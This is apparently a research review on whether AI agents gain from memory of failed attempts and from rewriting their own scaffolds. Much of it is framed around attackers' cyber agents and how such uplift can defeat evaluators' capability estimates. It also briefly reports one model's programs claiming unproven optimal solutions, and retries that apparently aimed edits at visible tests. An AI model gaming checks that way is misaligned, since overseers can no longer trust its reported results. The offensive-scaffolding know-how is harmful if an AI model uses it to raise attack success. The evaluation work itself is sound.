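Given the same number of attempts, the best policy for an agent that remembers its failures is at least as good as the best policy for one that doesn't. The agent with memory can use any policy available to the other by ignoring its record and starting each attempt as if it were the first.

The argument holds only if the budgets are equal and using memory takes up none of the budget. Reading notes uses some of the tokens and time that the agent could have used on the task. If reading notes reduces the attacker's attempts from 20 to 16, an agent with a 1 percent success rate per attempt must raise that rate to about 1.25 percent to break even. The argument also requires the target to treat both kinds of attempt alike, since a defender who notices the failures may shut the attacker out.

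The argument applies to the best policy, which a real agent may not follow. A person can ignore a misleading note, but a language model's next words depend on all the text in its context, so telling it to disregard a failed attempt may not remove that attempt's influence. *Why Retrying Fails* models this problem with a failed attempt that stays in the agent's context and makes errors more likely on the next attempt. Real agents misuse their memory, sometimes so badly that starting afresh works better.

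An agent that learns from failure can also do worse than independent attempts if it draws the wrong conclusion from an accurate record. Suppose the ring has 20 keys and the right one turns only 80 percent of the time. Someone who crosses off every key that fails has an 80 percent chance of getting in within 20 tries, and no chance after that. Strangers who each try one key at random have only a 56 percent chance after 20 tries, but their chance passes 80 percent on the fortieth. If the person keeping a record tried every key a second time, they would have a 96 percent chance after 40 tries.

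Even if the agent can't avoid such losses, the operator often can by deleting the notes. An attacker who is unsure whether memory helps could make ten fresh attempts and ten with memory. If each fresh attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, those ten alone give about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, whatever happens in the others. An attacker who can always start afresh can therefore do at least as well as with independent attempts, so a finding that memory lowers an agent's success rate doesn't justify an estimate below that level.

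### Repeated failure among people

How much people gain from failing repeatedly is an older question, and one study of it includes violent attackers. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, collected three large records of repeated attempts:

- 776,721 grant applications by 139,091 investigators to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where success meant getting funded;
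- 58,111 startup companies involving 253,579 people, where success meant a stock market listing or a high-value sale or merger;
- 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist organisations, where success meant killing at least one person.

The last failure before a success was better on average than the first, as measured by reviewers' scores, money invested or the number of people wounded, although for startups the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Luck alone doesn't explain this improvement, because it would make later attempts no better than the first. Simple learning would explain the improvement, but it would also make series of failures shorter than under luck alone, where long series become exponentially rarer with length. Long series were in fact more common than luck alone would produce.

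To explain this, Yin and colleagues built a model in which every attempt consists of many components, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. Each component has a quality between 0 and 1. For each component of a new attempt, the person either reuses the best version from the last *k* attempts or makes a new one of random quality. The person is less likely to replace a version of higher quality. If the best version has quality x, the chance of making a new one is (1 − x)^α, where α measures how strongly the person responds to quality.

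When an agent remembers none of its past attempts (*k* = 0), every attempt is independent and nothing improves. The model has a threshold at *k* = 1/α, so improvement doesn't grow steadily as *k* rises. Below the threshold, quality rises a little at first and then stalls, which Yin and colleagues call stagnation. Above it, attempts keep getting better and take less and less time to prepare, which they call progression. Once *k* exceeds 1/α + 1, remembering more attempts no longer affects the rate of improvement.

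The threshold exists because a good version has to survive long enough to be useful. When α = 0.6, the threshold is 1.67, and the person replaces a component with a quality of 0.99 about 6 percent of the time. With a memory of one attempt, a single replacement loses the component for good, so it lasts about 16 attempts. With a memory of two, it is lost only after two replacements in a row, so it lasts about 270 attempts. Excellent versions are rare, but above the threshold they last so long that they eventually dominate.

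In this model, remembering past attempts helps only if people can judge which ones were good. In the supplement, Yin and colleagues tried a variant where people reuse old versions regardless of quality, and all improvement vanished. In another variant, people judge imperfectly which old version was best. By its formula, someone with α = 0.6 and fairly poor judgement needs to remember four attempts to progress instead of two, and someone who can't tell good versions from bad stagnates however much they remember. An AI agent can easily store a record of every attempt, so the quality of its feedback is more likely to limit it than the length of its memory.

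The model also predicts that the conditional success rate falls as failures accumulate, even for people who are improving. In its simplest form, only a new version of something can succeed, and people reuse more old material the longer they keep failing. Yin and colleagues fitted a Weibull curve to the length of these series of failures. A shape parameter of 1 means the conditional success rate is constant, and a lower value means it falls. They found 0.67 for grants, 0.57 for startups and 0.13 for terrorist attacks, so the rate fell in all three even though attempts improved, whereas it rises in the skill example. On those curves, the rate at the tenth attempt is roughly 46, 37 and 13 percent of the rate at the first.

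A mixture of able and hopeless groups would also produce a falling rate, just as a mixture of easy and impossible tasks does. Yin and colleagues argue against this explanation, mainly because those who eventually succeeded and those who never did performed about equally well at the start. This is reasonable evidence for grant applications, because expert reviewers score them. For terrorist groups, performance is measured by the number of people wounded in an attack that killed no one, which is a weak indicator of a group's real capability.

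The other evidence on terrorist groups is also mixed. As the model predicts, groups that later killed someone wounded more people in their second failed attack than in their first, and the other groups did not. In the model, shrinking time between failures is also an early sign of eventual success, but it did not clearly distinguish the two kinds of group (P = 0.094, from 446 groups that succeeded and 321 that did not). According to the supplement, groups may leave their smaller attacks unclaimed, and killing is not always their aim. No one observed how many past attacks a group drew on, so *k* is inferred from the pattern of results.

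The study is moderate evidence that many human attackers keep trying after failure and that some improve as they do. It doesn't show that keeping records caused the improvement, because no group repeated its attacks without keeping records. The gaps between attacks also gave defenders time to respond, and Yin and colleagues note that past tactics can lose their value when they lead to tighter security. An AI agent working on a private copy of its target wouldn't face that response.

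## What the next attempt is given: transcripts, lessons and test output

An AI agent remembers a failed attempt only if text about it reaches a later prompt. The scaffold first records the attempt, usually as a log of every action and result. A program, a model or a person then shortens or interprets the log. That version goes into a file or database that outlasts the session, and the scaffold puts it in the next attempt's prompt or lets the agent look it up. Each of these steps can lose information the next attempt needed.

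*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* shows three forms of memory for the same failure. The agent had to fix a bug in Tornado, a Python library for web servers, and declared the task done without changing any file.

- The transcript is the log itself, cut to length. Here it contained the agent's one action and the output of the failed test.
- The lesson is the model's own account of the failure. The model named a file and a function it suspected, guessed that a check was the wrong way round, and added that it couldn't confirm this without seeing the code.
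- The error signals are facts that a fixed program extracts from the log. They included the name of the failing test, the error message and the fact that the agent had modified no files.

In this case, the agent fixed the bug on every retry, even without memory.

A fourth form is a store of entries built up over many tasks. One such system, ReasoningBank, prompts the model to work out why a run failed and write at most three entries (prompt reprinted in *Auto-Dreamer*, 2026). The entries must leave out product names and other details of the task so that they apply to similar tasks. The system later searches the store for entries that suit a new task, but this search can go wrong. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the search in its own memory system, which selected a matching entry 75 percent of the time when the store held one and still selected an entry 38 percent of the time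 when the store held no match.

The wording of a lesson matters because the next attempt may follow it literally. According to the note-writing prompt in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a bare "X does not work" rules out X everywhere, even if X failed under only one condition. One remedy is to link each lesson to the transcript it came from and prompt the agent to consult the transcript when in doubt, as Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) did in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*. On new tasks, their agent averaged 90.2 with the links and 87.0 with the same lessons alone.

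### From Reflexion to current memory systems

Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early and influential method for retrying with lessons. After each failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, the environment resets, and the agent tries again with its reflections in the prompt. *CoMem* (2026) writes attempt number *k* as a random draw from the model:

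yₖ ∼ p(y | x, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁)

Here x is the task and r₁ to rₖ₋₁ are the reflections so far. *CoMem* adds that the reflections tend to repeat the same explanation, because the model that failed also writes them.

ExpeL (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) carries lessons from one task to another. Lee and colleagues say that it keeps a list of rules and reviews the whole list against each successful run, adding, editing or removing rules. Because ExpeL needs successful runs, *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) excludes it from a comparison of methods that learn only from failures.

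Bai and colleagues gave three inexpensive models up to six attempts per task on two benchmarks, one made up of short web-page exercises and the other set in a simulated online shop. Reflexion solved more tasks than retries without memory in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and fewer in the other two. In the shop, it raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 39 to 55 of 100 goals but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50 to 46, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

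In a separate experiment with household tasks, an agent that always saw its reflections when retrying solved 76 percent of tasks within six attempts, and one that never saw them solved 75 percent, though they solved partly different tasks. An agent that saw its reflections on about three retries in four solved 81 percent. That was the best of several schedules, so it may overstate the benefit, but it supports the idea that an attacker would benefit from mixing retries with memory and retries without it.

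Memory systems for agents are now in everyday use. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, carries knowledge from one session to the next in two kinds of files: instructions that the user writes and notes that Claude writes for itself. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index load at the start of every session, and Claude opens the more detailed files when it needs them. Claude Code deletes transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes until Claude or the user removes them, so a lesson can remain after the transcript needed to check it is gone.

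By default, Claude doesn't save anything in these notes that it can work out from the code, including debugging fixes, so they aren't a log of failures. But it will save what a user asks it to remember, so an operator who wants a record of failed attempts can ask for one. Anthropic also advises users to add an instruction when Claude makes the same mistake twice.

A memory service, such as the one Anthropic sells for its managed agents, can also pass information from one attempt to the next, and so can a person who pastes an error message into the next prompt. If the person adds a diagnosis that the model couldn't have made, the next attempt's success is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

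### A controlled comparison on real bugs

The study of Python bugs took its 75 bugs, including the one in Tornado, from 12 projects. The agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini and made six first attempts at each bug. In each attempt it could give at most eight responses, using each one to run a command, run the tests or declare the task done. After each of the 181 failed first attempts, the researchers reset the code and ran one retry under each of five conditions.

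| What the retry was given | Failures fixed | Gain over a plain retry, in points (95% interval) | Fixed without breaking other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain retry) | 29.8% | – | 28.2% |
| Transcript | 39.2% | 9.4 (−0.5 to 18.9) | 33.1% |
| Lesson | 37.2% | 7.2 (−2.3 to 17.4) | 35.6% |
| Error signals | 35.4% | 5.5 (−1.2 to 12.8) | 30.4% |
| Lesson and error signals | 39.8% | 9.9 (1.5 to 19.1) | 30.9% |

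None of the gains was significant after correction for four comparisons. Together, the intervals range from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 19, so the true success rate with memory could be anywhere from about 28 to 49 percent, and the data can't distinguish a modest gain from none. Such estimates are also unstable. After 46 of the 75 tasks, the transcript led by 18.6 points and the result looked significant, but on the other 29 tasks it trailed by 5.9 points.

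The lessons did no better than the transcripts they summarised. Retries with lessons fixed 1.7 percentage points fewer failures, with an interval from 8.7 fewer to 4.9 more. They were also more expensive because writing a lesson took an extra call to the model. A plain retry cost about 2.1 cents, a retry with a transcript 2.5 cents and one with a lesson 3.0 cents, so ten retries with lessons cost as much as about fourteen plain ones. A replication with the larger gpt-5.4 had only 85 failures to retry. Compared with plain retries, those with transcripts fixed 10.6 points more failures and those with lessons 7.1 points more, but both intervals ran from about -9 to more than 20 points.

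Much of the apparent benefit of memory came from getting the agent to make an edit at all. In the main experiment, 31 percent of plain retries edited no source file, compared with 14 percent of retries with a transcript. Among retries that edited a file the correct fix also changes, 44 percent succeeded without memory and 46 percent with a transcript. Nearly every retry that made any edit changed such a file, so there was little room for memory to help the agent find where to edit.

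So the agent may only have needed to be told that it had failed. All four memory prompts opened with a notice saying so, and the plain retry had none. The researchers therefore ran new retries, including a condition with only the notice.

| Model | Plain retry | Notice only | Transcript | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini (156 failures) | 28% | 31% | 43% | 37% |
| gpt-5.4 (85 failures) | 48% | 41% | 58% | 47% |

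The notice alone made no significant difference for either model. The smaller model did 12 points better with the transcript than with the notice, which was the only significant result among twelve planned comparisons. This is modest evidence, because the researchers corrected for three comparisons at a time rather than all twelve, but it suggests that the agent used the record of what it had tried.

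The last column of the first table comes from a later check against each project's full set of tests. Retries that had seen the earlier attempt's test output broke something else more often. Among retries that fixed the bug, 11 of 71 with a transcript and 16 of 72 with both a lesson and error signals failed tests that the correct fix passes, compared with 3 of 67 with a lesson alone and 3 of 54 with no memory. The agent may have aimed its changes at the tests it could see. These failures make memory less useful to a software developer. An attacker may not care about side effects as long as the attack works, so the larger gains in the second column may be more relevant to misuse.

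The choice of memory mattered much less than which failure the agent was retrying. Of the 181 failures, 63 were fixed under none of the five conditions and 17 were fixed under all five. If every failure had been equally hard to fix, the success rates in the table would imply about 19 and about one. The agent may still be able to fix some of the 63, because even with a 45 percent chance of success on each retry, all five retries would fail about 5 percent of the time.

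The limit of eight responses makes the results hard to extend to long attacks. In 131 of the 449 first attempts, the agent used all eight, so some failures were unfinished work rather than wrong fixes. With a higher limit, a plain retry might finish such work, and memory would then help less. But eight responses also leave an agent little time to discover anything worth passing on. After hours of exploring a network, it could pass on passwords, maps and dead ends that the next attempt would otherwise need hours to find again.

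### Feedback that identifies the fault

The gains were larger in an experiment where the feedback often explained what was wrong. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to write programs that solve large planning problems by a prescribed method. A program had to run, find a solution within 1 percent of the best possible, and use the method properly, which another model judged by reading the code. After a failure, the agent either started again from the original task or received its earlier program along with advice. The model that had written the program also wrote the advice, after reading the program, its output and the judge's explanation.

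Of 119 failed first attempts, the first retry fixed 94 with this help and 67 without it. The benefit depended on the kind of feedback. When the judge had named a breach of the method, the next informed attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the agent was told only that its solution wasn't good enough, the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64. The failures in the second group may also have been harder to fix, but a precise explanation gives an agent more usable information than a failing score.

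Much of the early lead came from one model, Claude Sonnet 5. Its programs often reported that a solution was the best possible without proving it, and they kept doing so when the model started again from scratch. If those cases count as successes, the lead on the first retry shrinks from 27 to 8. Even with those cases counted as failures, the two approaches had fixed 117 and 110 of the 119 failures by the tenth attempt. The informed retries also had the earlier program to build on, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test how much the program helped without the advice.

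### Whether failures alone teach much

When a test is used to support a claim that an agent can't do a task, the agent may never have succeeded at that task, so every record it could learn from describes a failure. Song and colleagues provide some evidence on how useful such records are. Their system runs eight attempts at a task in parallel, compares them, and stores a lesson for later tasks. They tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, and grouped the later tasks by how the eight attempts behind each lesson had turned out.

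| Results of the eight attempts behind the lesson | Later tasks | Average gain in success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All failed | 183 | 3.3 |
| Most failed | 140 | 13.0 |
| Half failed | 24 | 55.8 |
| Most succeeded | 124 | 23.0 |

Lessons from attempts that all failed helped least. The largest gain rests on only 24 tasks, so it deserves little weight.

Two examples show how useful a single success can be. In one task, the agent had to create a project on a code-hosting site and add two members. It failed in seven of eight attempts, in some of them because it followed an "invite" link that only led to documentation. Comparing the failures with the success produced a lesson about the correct procedure. With that lesson, the agent went from zero to eight successes in eight attempts on each of four similar tasks. In another task, the agent miscalculated how much a customer had spent on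 food in all eight attempts. The resulting lesson took it from zero to eight successes on one later task but left it at zero on another.

The second lesson also relied on information that a real agent would often lack. On these tasks, the model that diagnosed each failure had access to the correct answer, so it could detect that the agent had left out a cake topper and a share of the shipping cost. Without an answer key, lessons from complete failure might add even less than 3.3 points.

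But the comparison between groups isn't a fair test of the lessons. If all eight attempts at a task fail, similar later tasks are probably hard too, and even a good lesson might not be enough to solve them. Song and colleagues didn't randomly assign lessons to tasks, so harder tasks may partly explain the smaller gain. They also measured gains on later tasks, whereas an attacker would retry the same task.

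Retries at the same task give more hopeful evidence that agents can learn from failures alone. Bai and colleagues stopped each series of attempts at the first success, so all the memory came from failures. Their method, VEX², has the model list several approaches after each failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. With two of the three models, it solved 16 and 17 of the 100 shopping goals that six plain attempts had missed, and it also solved every goal that the plain attempts had solved. With the third model, it solved 15 goals that the plain attempts had missed but failed at 7 that they had solved.

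*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compares the effects of learning from failure and from success. An agent based on GPT-5.5 worked through long series of tasks that each required finding and using several software tools. After every 20 tasks, the system updated separate lists of lessons from what had worked and what had not. The results below cover 720 tasks per condition.

| Lessons available | Needed tools found | Average turns per task | Correct final answers |
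|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures made the agent search more widely, while lessons from successes helped it work more efficiently. Both kinds improved the final answers, with no significant difference between them. An agent that hasn't yet found an approach that works needs a wider search.

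In this study, a failure could be a single bad step in an otherwise successful run, and a failed run could contain steps worth repeating. Similarly, in an attack with several stages, an agent that has never reached the final machine may still have found a way into the network, so its record can contain useful successes even though every attempt counts as a failure. The agent has much less to learn from when the only feedback is that the attempt failed.

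An evaluator therefore can't assume that memory helps as much on tasks the agent has never solved as on tasks it sometimes solves. The Hippo results suggest that it may help less on the never-solved tasks, but even a small average gain can undermine a claim that the agent can't do something. Across 183 tasks, an average gain of 3.3 percentage points could mean that the agent now always solves six tasks it never solved before, and the claim would fail if one of those six represented a serious harm.

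An attacker may also be able to give the agent the success it lacks by letting it practise on an easier version of the target and keep its notes. Developers who test easier versions of a task to show a margin of safety could check for this by giving the agent its notes from any success when it attempts the harder version.

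## Rewriting the agent after each failure

A note from a failed attempt adds text to the next prompt and leaves the rest of the scaffold unchanged. A system can also use the failure to change the agent's standing instructions, its tools or its workflow (the order in which it plans, acts and checks). The two approaches overlap, since a lesson added to the prompt is already a new instruction. But rewriting the agent can also give it things that a note can't, such as a script that removes useless text from long program output. None of this requires changing the model itself, so an attacker can do it with a model they only rent.

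### Refining the prompt on a small budget

The prompt rewriting that Wei and colleagues tested is a light version of this. The model read the log of the latest failed attempt, its own earlier advice, and the reason the run had ended. It then wrote one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The scaffold added this advice to the task description for the next attempt. The model got no outside help beyond learning whether it had succeeded.

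The test set was 36 challenges from a hacking competition for high-school students. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, is old and small by current standards, with a 2024 release date and 32 billion parameters. It solved 58 percent of the challenges on a single attempt. With 8 GPU hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost under $36, an attacker could raise that rate to over 81 percent. Wei and colleagues compared five ways of spending the budget and found that prompt refinement worked best. They conclude that pass@*k* does not measure the whole threat.

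Their counts of unsolved challenges show that most of the gain came simply from trying again.

| Attempts per challenge | Unsolved after independent attempts | Unsolved when the prompt is refined after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

Ten independent attempts raised the single-attempt success rate by 39 percent, and ten refined attempts raised it by 40 percent. Refinement was never ahead by as much as one challenge. Both series began with the same agent, but the refined series happened to start worse, so more of its early failures may have been bad luck that any second attempt would fix. Wei and colleagues also credit refinement with nearly eliminating failures caused by badly formatted output, but those failures became just as rare over ten independent attempts.

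Refined attempts also used more compute. The budget allowed up to 33 independent attempts at each challenge, but at most 15 refined ones. At that rate, five refined attempts used about as much compute as eleven independent ones, yet they left 8.0 challenges unsolved, compared with 7.0 after ten independent attempts. This comparison is rough because later attempts use less compute as the agent drops solved challenges. Wei and colleagues also still rank refinement first at the full 8 GPU hours. Their conclusion about pass@*k* may well be right, but this experiment supports it less strongly than the 40 percent figure suggests.

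The model also rewrote its own workflow in advance, using 54 practice challenges from the same competition. After two rounds of rewriting, a single attempt left 13.2 of the 36 test challenges unsolved, down from 16.2. Seven more rounds brought no further improvement. Practising like this could help against a target that can't be reset, where an attacker may get only one try. Each round took about 2 GPU hours to test the new workflow and 0.06 to write it.

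### How CyberEvolver revises an agent

CyberEvolver, the system built by Fan and colleagues, changes much more of the agent. It works on one target at a time and starts from a deliberately minimal agent that issues one command per step. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. Run the agent on the target, and stop if the verifier reports success.
2. Summarise the log in stretches of ten steps, keeping key details such as error messages word for word and compressing the rest.
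3. Diagnose the failure. A model lists what the run established and ranks the agent's weaknesses. For each weakness, it gives a cause, something the agent could have done instead, and rival explanations with the evidence that would rule them out.
4. Score the run's progress from 0 to 100. The system uses the scores only to rank versions of the agent against each other.
5. Rewrite the agent in four layers, with a separate model call for each. The layers are the overall strategy, the rules for using the command line, the code and templates that present results to the model, and a library of how-to documents that the agent opens when it needs them. The model can leave a layer unchanged, and the system undoes edits that break the agent.
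6. Keep the two most promising versions, make three new versions of each, and run those.

The search uses at most 16 runs per target: one for the original agent, one for each of its first three successors, and one for each agent in two further generations of six. This is a beam search, which carries several candidates forward and drops the weaker ones.

The library changed most often, in 89 percent of rewrites. It also kept growing, because the model almost never deleted a document. On one competition challenge, which only 4.1 percent of 1,096 human teams had solved, the original agent spent its whole run on a dead end. A third-generation version solved the challenge in 18 steps.

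### Sixteen runs per target

Fan and colleagues tested four open-weight models, released between July 2025 and February 2026, on four sets of tasks. One set had 192 competition challenges, and another had 33 penetration tests (simulated break-ins). The other two used the same 40 real software vulnerabilities, one with a description of the flaw and one without. Increasing the number of independent runs from 4 to 16 gained the unchanged agent only 1.4 percentage points, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and task set.

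The self-revising agent beat the unchanged agent's 16-run result by an average of 13.6 percentage points. It was ahead in every combination, by 5 to 39 points, although 5 points is only two tasks out of 40. Wei and colleagues advise evaluators to keep adding attempts until the success rate levels off. The unchanged agent's success rate had nearly levelled off after four runs, but the same models could still solve many more of the tasks once the scaffold changed.

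A simpler method called ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) revises only a playbook of written advice, not the agent's code or tools. Fan and colleagues first gave it one playbook for all targets and four attempts at each. Compared with 16 independent runs of the unchanged agent, ACE ranged from 15.1 points worse to 12.1 points better, and was worse in 10 of the 16 combinations. ACE had a quarter as many attempts, but it also averaged about 2 points worse than four independent runs. Advice from one target seems to have helped little on the next and may sometimes have hurt.

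ACE did better when it had a separate playbook for each target and 16 attempts, so that it retried using notes from its earlier failures. Its solve rate was then about 3.8 points higher on average than that of 16 independent runs, and lower in only three combinations. This gain from notes about the same target was a little over a quarter of what CyberEvolver gained by rewriting the whole scaffold.

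### Whether equal runs mean equal compute

Two methods that each get up to 16 runs may still use different amounts of computing. Fan and colleagues report that CyberEvolver used 17.5 percent fewer tokens than the unchanged agent. Part of this difference may come from stopping early, since both methods stop once they solve a target and CyberEvolver solved more targets.

It is also unclear whether the token count includes the calls that summarise, diagnose and rewrite. A full search makes 60 rewriting calls (15 new versions with four layers each) and perhaps as many again for summaries and diagnoses. The runs make roughly 400 calls. If the count excludes the extra calls, the saving would disappear once they used about 21 percent as many tokens as the runs.

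For most of the tasks, this would hardly matter. The unchanged agent gained 1.4 points from four times as many runs, so a few more runs would close little of CyberEvolver's 13.6-point lead. The result is less secure for the vulnerabilities with a description, where going from 4 to 16 independent runs added 3.6 points and CyberEvolver led by only 6.9.

### Learning or variety

Some of CyberEvolver's gain may come from using varied agents rather than from learning from failure. Sixteen runs of one agent share its weaknesses, so sixteen different agents might do better even if their differences weren't based on earlier failures.

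Fan and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, in a setting where the full system solved 37.5 percent of tasks.

| Version of the system | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 37.5% |
| Plain summary of the run, no diagnosis | 32.5% |
| One chain of successive rewrites, no beam search | 30.0% |
| One general rewrite instead of four separate layers | 27.5% |

The full system's score matches its result with the model Kimi-K2.5 on the 40 vulnerabilities without a description, so the comparison may have been run in that setting, where 16 independent runs solved 20 percent. If so, a single chain of rewrites kept 10 of the 17.5 points gained over independent runs, and the search over variants accounts for less than half of the improvement. The versions differ by only two to four tasks, though, which could be partly luck. Every version also received the failed run in some form,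 so the comparison doesn't show what 16 varied agents would achieve without information about failures.

Other evidence suggests that both the search and the diagnosis are useful. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) found that the quality of the diagnosis was the main limit on improving an agent within a fixed budget. It also recommends running several independent searches instead of one long one, and keeping a log of past edits so that the system doesn't use its budget rediscovering the same fixes.

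HGM, a system for self-improving coding agents, shows how rewriting an agent can go wrong without a diagnosis of its failures. Fan and colleagues gave it 640 runs on the same 40 vulnerabilities, an average of 16 each. HGM could edit any part of the agent, but it chose between versions based only on whether their runs had succeeded. Most of its edits added wrappers around programs the agent could already use. All its versions together solved 25 percent of the tasks.

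CyberEvolver started from a minimal scaffold, which may also have made rewriting look better than it would for a well-built agent. Some of the rewrites may only have added what a good engineer would have included from the start. On these 40 tasks with Kimi-K2.5, a human-designed team of agents that did not revise itself solved 35 percent in four attempts, close to CyberEvolver's 37.5 percent. But across all 16 combinations, the best human-designed agents, again with only four attempts per target, trailed CyberEvolver by an average of 14 points, so the weak starting point is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

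### A comparison with simpler methods

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewriting the scaffold, which the paper calls the harness, beats simpler uses of the same number of runs. It gave each of four methods five runs per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The first method made independent attempts. The second, sequential refinement, gave each attempt a summary of the previous one. The third rewrote a separate scaffold for each task after every attempt, as CyberEvolver does, but without keeping several versions. The fourth, harness evolution, rewrote one scaffold shared by all the tasks.

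When the agents received the test results, harness evolution solved 86.2 percent of tasks at least once, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Independent attempts solved 86.0 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that rewriting does not consistently outperform simpler methods on this benchmark.

Sequential refinement, one of the simpler methods, had the best average over five runs. It also uses earlier failures to guide its retries, so this is not evidence against learning from failure. The table below compares these results with those for CyberEvolver and for ACE with a separate playbook per target.

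| Tasks | Runs per task | Solved by independent attempts | Solved with notes or a summary | Solved by rewriting the scaffold for that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, average of 16 combinations (Fan and colleagues) | 16 | 29.5% | 33.3% | 43.0% |
| Terminal-Bench, average of two models (Wang and colleagues) | 5 | 86.0% | 91.8% | 89.3% |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 only (Wang and colleagues) | 10 | 88.7% | 93.1% | 94.4% |

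In each row, both ways of learning from failure beat independent attempts. It is less clear whether rewriting adds anything beyond what notes provide. It clearly did on the cybersecurity tasks, but on Terminal-Bench, notes were ahead of rewriting after five runs and slightly behind after ten. Small gaps on Terminal-Bench mean little, because one task is worth 1.1 points and each figure averages only two repetitions.

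The Terminal-Bench comparison also leaves out the cost of rewriting the agent. Wang and colleagues say this is small compared with the cost of a run, and that including it would strengthen their case against rewriting.

Reliable feedback made a large difference. Without test results, the agent had to judge its own work and submit one final answer. Averaged over three models, a single run solved 68.2 percent of tasks. Picking the best of five independent attempts raised this to 72.3 percent, rewriting for each task to 71.8 percent, and sequential refinement to 69.3 percent. Harness evolution lowered the average to 67.4 percent, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3 to 69.7 percent. So an agent that can't tell whether it has failed may make itself worse by rewriting itself.

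### Where rewriting has room to help

Wang and colleagues suggest that rewriting the agent can improve little on Terminal-Bench. Agents already solve most of the tasks with a command line and a basic prompt, and the remaining failures may come from the model's limits. Most rewrites recorded fixes for particular tasks, such as the right order of commands, which a competent agent could often work out again within a single run. CyberEvolver had more room for improvement, since the unchanged agent left about 70 percent of its tasks unsolved after 16 runs.

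They tested this explanation on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The agents could revise their scaffold at any point during one long run, so this tested learning within a session.

| Model | Average score, fixed scaffold | With notes | With notes, skills and tools it wrote itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
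| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen. With notes alone, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 moves. When it could write a tool to compare the symbols, it cleared all six in 256 moves.

These scores reward using fewer moves as well as succeeding, so they exaggerate the benefit for someone who only cares about success. With its own tools, GPT-5.6 Terra completed an average of 4.8 levels per game, compared with 4.6 using notes alone. The agents that rewrote themselves could also do more computing, because the budget was 2,000 moves per game and writing a tool didn't count as a move.

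A second test set a 12-hour limit that included time spent on rewriting. Across five long strategy and simulation games, rewriting raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. These gains are smaller and rest on two repetitions of each game, but the time limit makes the comparison fairer.

### Changes that work on only one task

A scaffold improved on some tasks may not help on others. Wang and colleagues ran harness evolution on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, chose the best version using 10 more, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2 percent both before and after the evolution. ACE's shared playbook had a similar problem with cybersecurity targets.

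Some general habits carry over to new tasks, at least for weak models. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (Nguyen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 134 new household tasks in a text simulation. Rewriting only the model's rules for checking and correcting itself, using 32 practice runs, raised its success rate from 64.2 to 76.1 percent. One new rule was not to repeat an action that had done nothing. A second version, made with 64 practice runs, reached 72.4 percent, a gain that was not statistically significant.

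Nguyen and colleagues also divided 64 practice runs equally among four parts of the scaffold. Sixteen runs per part were too few for their method to accept any changes, so the final scaffold was identical to the original. It scored 65.7 percent, compared with 64.2 for the original, which gives some idea of how much these results vary by chance.

An attacker's agent only has to succeed against one target, so its changes to itself don't need to help on other tasks. If an evaluator improves a scaffold on practice tasks and sees no benefit on the proxy tasks, rewriting might still help an attacker. To find out, the evaluator has to let the agent fail at a proxy task, rewrite itself and try the same task again.

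## How memory of failure can mislead an agent

In most experiments so far, letting an agent keep notes on its failures and use them when it tried again raised success rates on average, as it seemed to in the study of Python bugs. But for some models and tasks, the notes made no difference or made results worse, usually because the agent stayed too close to what it had already tried.

### Returning to the failed plan

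*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had agents play puzzle games by looking at screenshots and clicking. In one of the games, Bolt Unscrew, the player moves screws to free a set of boards. A screw that moves without freeing a board takes up one of a few free holes, and once the holes run out, the level is lost. No message appears when this happens, but further moves stop working.

The researchers took 24 attempts that GPT-5.6 Sol had lost and had the model retry each level from the start. On each retry, it had either no memory of the failed attempt, the history of that attempt, or its own summary of what had gone wrong. In a follow-up, they repeated this with six failures and three models. None of the 126 retries completed the level.

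This result can't show that memory does harm, because the retries without memory also scored zero. It also can't rule out a small benefit, because each condition had only 42 retries, and an agent with a 7 percent success rate would fail all 42 about 5 percent of the time.

In 79 percent of retries, the agent ended up in the same dead end as before. In the follow-up, this happened on 12 of 18 retries without memory, 16 of 18 with the history and 15 of 18 with the summary. Those differences could easily be chance, but there is no sign that memory helped the agent avoid its earlier mistake.

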